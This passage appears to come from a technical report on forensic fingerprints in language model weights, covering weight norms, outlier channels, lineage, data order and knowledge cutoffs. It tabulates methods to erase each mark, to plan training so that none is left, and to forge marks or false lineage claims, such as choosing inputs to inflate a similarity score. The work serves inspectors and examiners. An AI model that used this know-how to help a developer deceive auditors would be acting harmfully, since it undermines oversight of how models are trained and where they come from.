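| Weight norms | Ratio η/λ | Rescaling | Arithmetic | Inferred |
| Layer imbalance and sharpness | Limits on the learning rate | Rescaling | Arithmetic | Inferred |
| Spectrum of a single matrix | Muon or AdamW | Linear mapping | Arithmetic | Inferred |
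| Outlier channels | Adam-like optimizer | Rotating the hidden state | Arithmetic | Inferred |
| Short token vectors | Tokens missing from the data | Overwriting the vectors | Arithmetic | Inferred |
| Direct similarity of weights | Lineage | Reordering | Arithmetic | Tested |
| SELF, GhostSpec | Lineage | Distillation into new weights | New training run | Rewriting and fine-tuning tested and failed; distillation inferred |
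| Thakur and Khoury's score | Lineage | Distillation into new weights | New training run | Tested on small models |
| SeedPrint | Starting weights | Training from another seed | New training run | Further training tested and failed |
| Trace of data order | Order of the corpus | Fine-tuning that damages recall of pretraining text | Little computing, much quality | Tested on one small model; failed on a larger one |
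| Recited text | Particular documents | Unlearning | Further training, with a risk of recovery | Tested |
| Knowledge of later events | Earliest end of training | Unlearning | Further training and lost knowledge | Partly tested |
| Shared habits of prediction | Overlapping data | Training on other data | New training run | Inferred |

"Arithmetic" in the table means minutes or hours of work on an ordinary computer. Most of those entries are inferred because the transformations provably preserve the network's outputs, so little is left to test. The entries that require a new training run are less certain, since there may be an undiscovered method that needs less computation.

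### Planning ahead

A developer who plans before training can avoid leaving a mark, often with no extra effort. Hyperball resets the weight norms after every step. OrthoAdam prevents outlier channels in some designs, and a network trained with Adam resists the known attacks that reconstruct images. Leaving books or recent news out of the training data is far more reliable than removing them from the model afterward, although some later information may still get in.

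Keeping the data order secret also defeats the order test, because an inspector can't check a model against an undisclosed order. To prevent this, inspectors could require developers to commit to the order before training starts.

Planning helps less when a developer wants to train with one optimizer and declare another. The developer could switch to the declared optimizer near the end of training, but marks from earlier training may persist, as SigLIP2's outliers mostly did. Nobody seems to have measured how long training must continue after the switch for the spectrum to match what the declared optimizer would produce.

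A developer can also plan only for the tests it knows about. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't change the copies that other people hold, and examiners can run newer tests on them. For example, SeedPrint, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, applies to older models whose developers had no reason to disguise the starting weights.

### Erasing a mark and forging one

Easy erasure weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. Suppose, for illustration, that a fingerprint matches 98% of copied models and 1% of unrelated ones. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 98 in favour of copying, and no match has a ratio of 0.02. If half of all copiers scrub their models successfully, the fingerprint matches only 49% of copies. A match still has a ratio of 49, but no match now has a ratio of 0.52, which is very weak evidence against copying.

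A developer can also forge a mark, which makes finding one weaker evidence. The weight norm is as easy to forge as to erase, since the developer can choose any ratio of learning rate to weight decay (η/λ) and rescale the weights to match. A norm that agrees with the declared settings is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is true. Knowledge is much easier to forge than to erase. A short final stage of training on recent text can make a model look years newer, but no comparable step makes it look older.

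Altering a model's weights to fake its lineage appears to be hard. When Zhang and colleagues tried to give Llama 2 7B the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, the distance to Qwen fell only from 57.4 to about 52.7. The model's perplexity on a standard test text reached 4,071, far above the 60 they considered unacceptable.

Someone who falsely claims that a model was derived from theirs may not need to change any weights, because some fingerprints depend on input text, and whoever picks the text can influence the result. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models using REEF, a method that compares hidden states. The similarities ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on one dataset and from 0.59 to 0.68 on another. Using a different method, HuRef, they then searched for an input that would make Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B appear similar, and the similarity rose from 28% to 95%.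 An examiner can guard against this by choosing the inputs independently of the accuser or by using a test that needs no inputs.

Shang and colleagues tested a subtler false claim, in which someone presents a model's grandparent or another close relative as its direct parent. Their method ranked a true parent above a false one 95% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the type of model. The distinction matters where credit or licence fees go to the direct parent.

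### Traces of the scrubbing

Some disguises can themselves be detected, such as a rescaling that leaves an attention head's paired matrices far out of balance. An examiner would also notice if a developer rotated the hidden state to hide outlier channels but left the folded normalization scales at exactly 1, because training moves those scales. A careful evader could just as easily choose more ordinary-looking values.

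Traces of further training are harder to hide from an examiner who has the suspected base model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning with small adapters adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that the base model's main directions don't contain. Their own comparison of directions could distinguish models with the same base by the amount of fine-tuning data and the method of fine-tuning. An evader who fine-tuned a copied model to obscure its origin might therefore add evidence of the fine-tuning.

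Such traces are weak evidence of bad faith, because honest developers also fine-tune models and compression tools routinely rescale weights. They are stronger evidence when they contradict a declaration, such as a company's claim that it released its weights unchanged after training. Even then, they show only that somebody altered the file, and they don't restore the norms or imbalances that the alteration destroyed.
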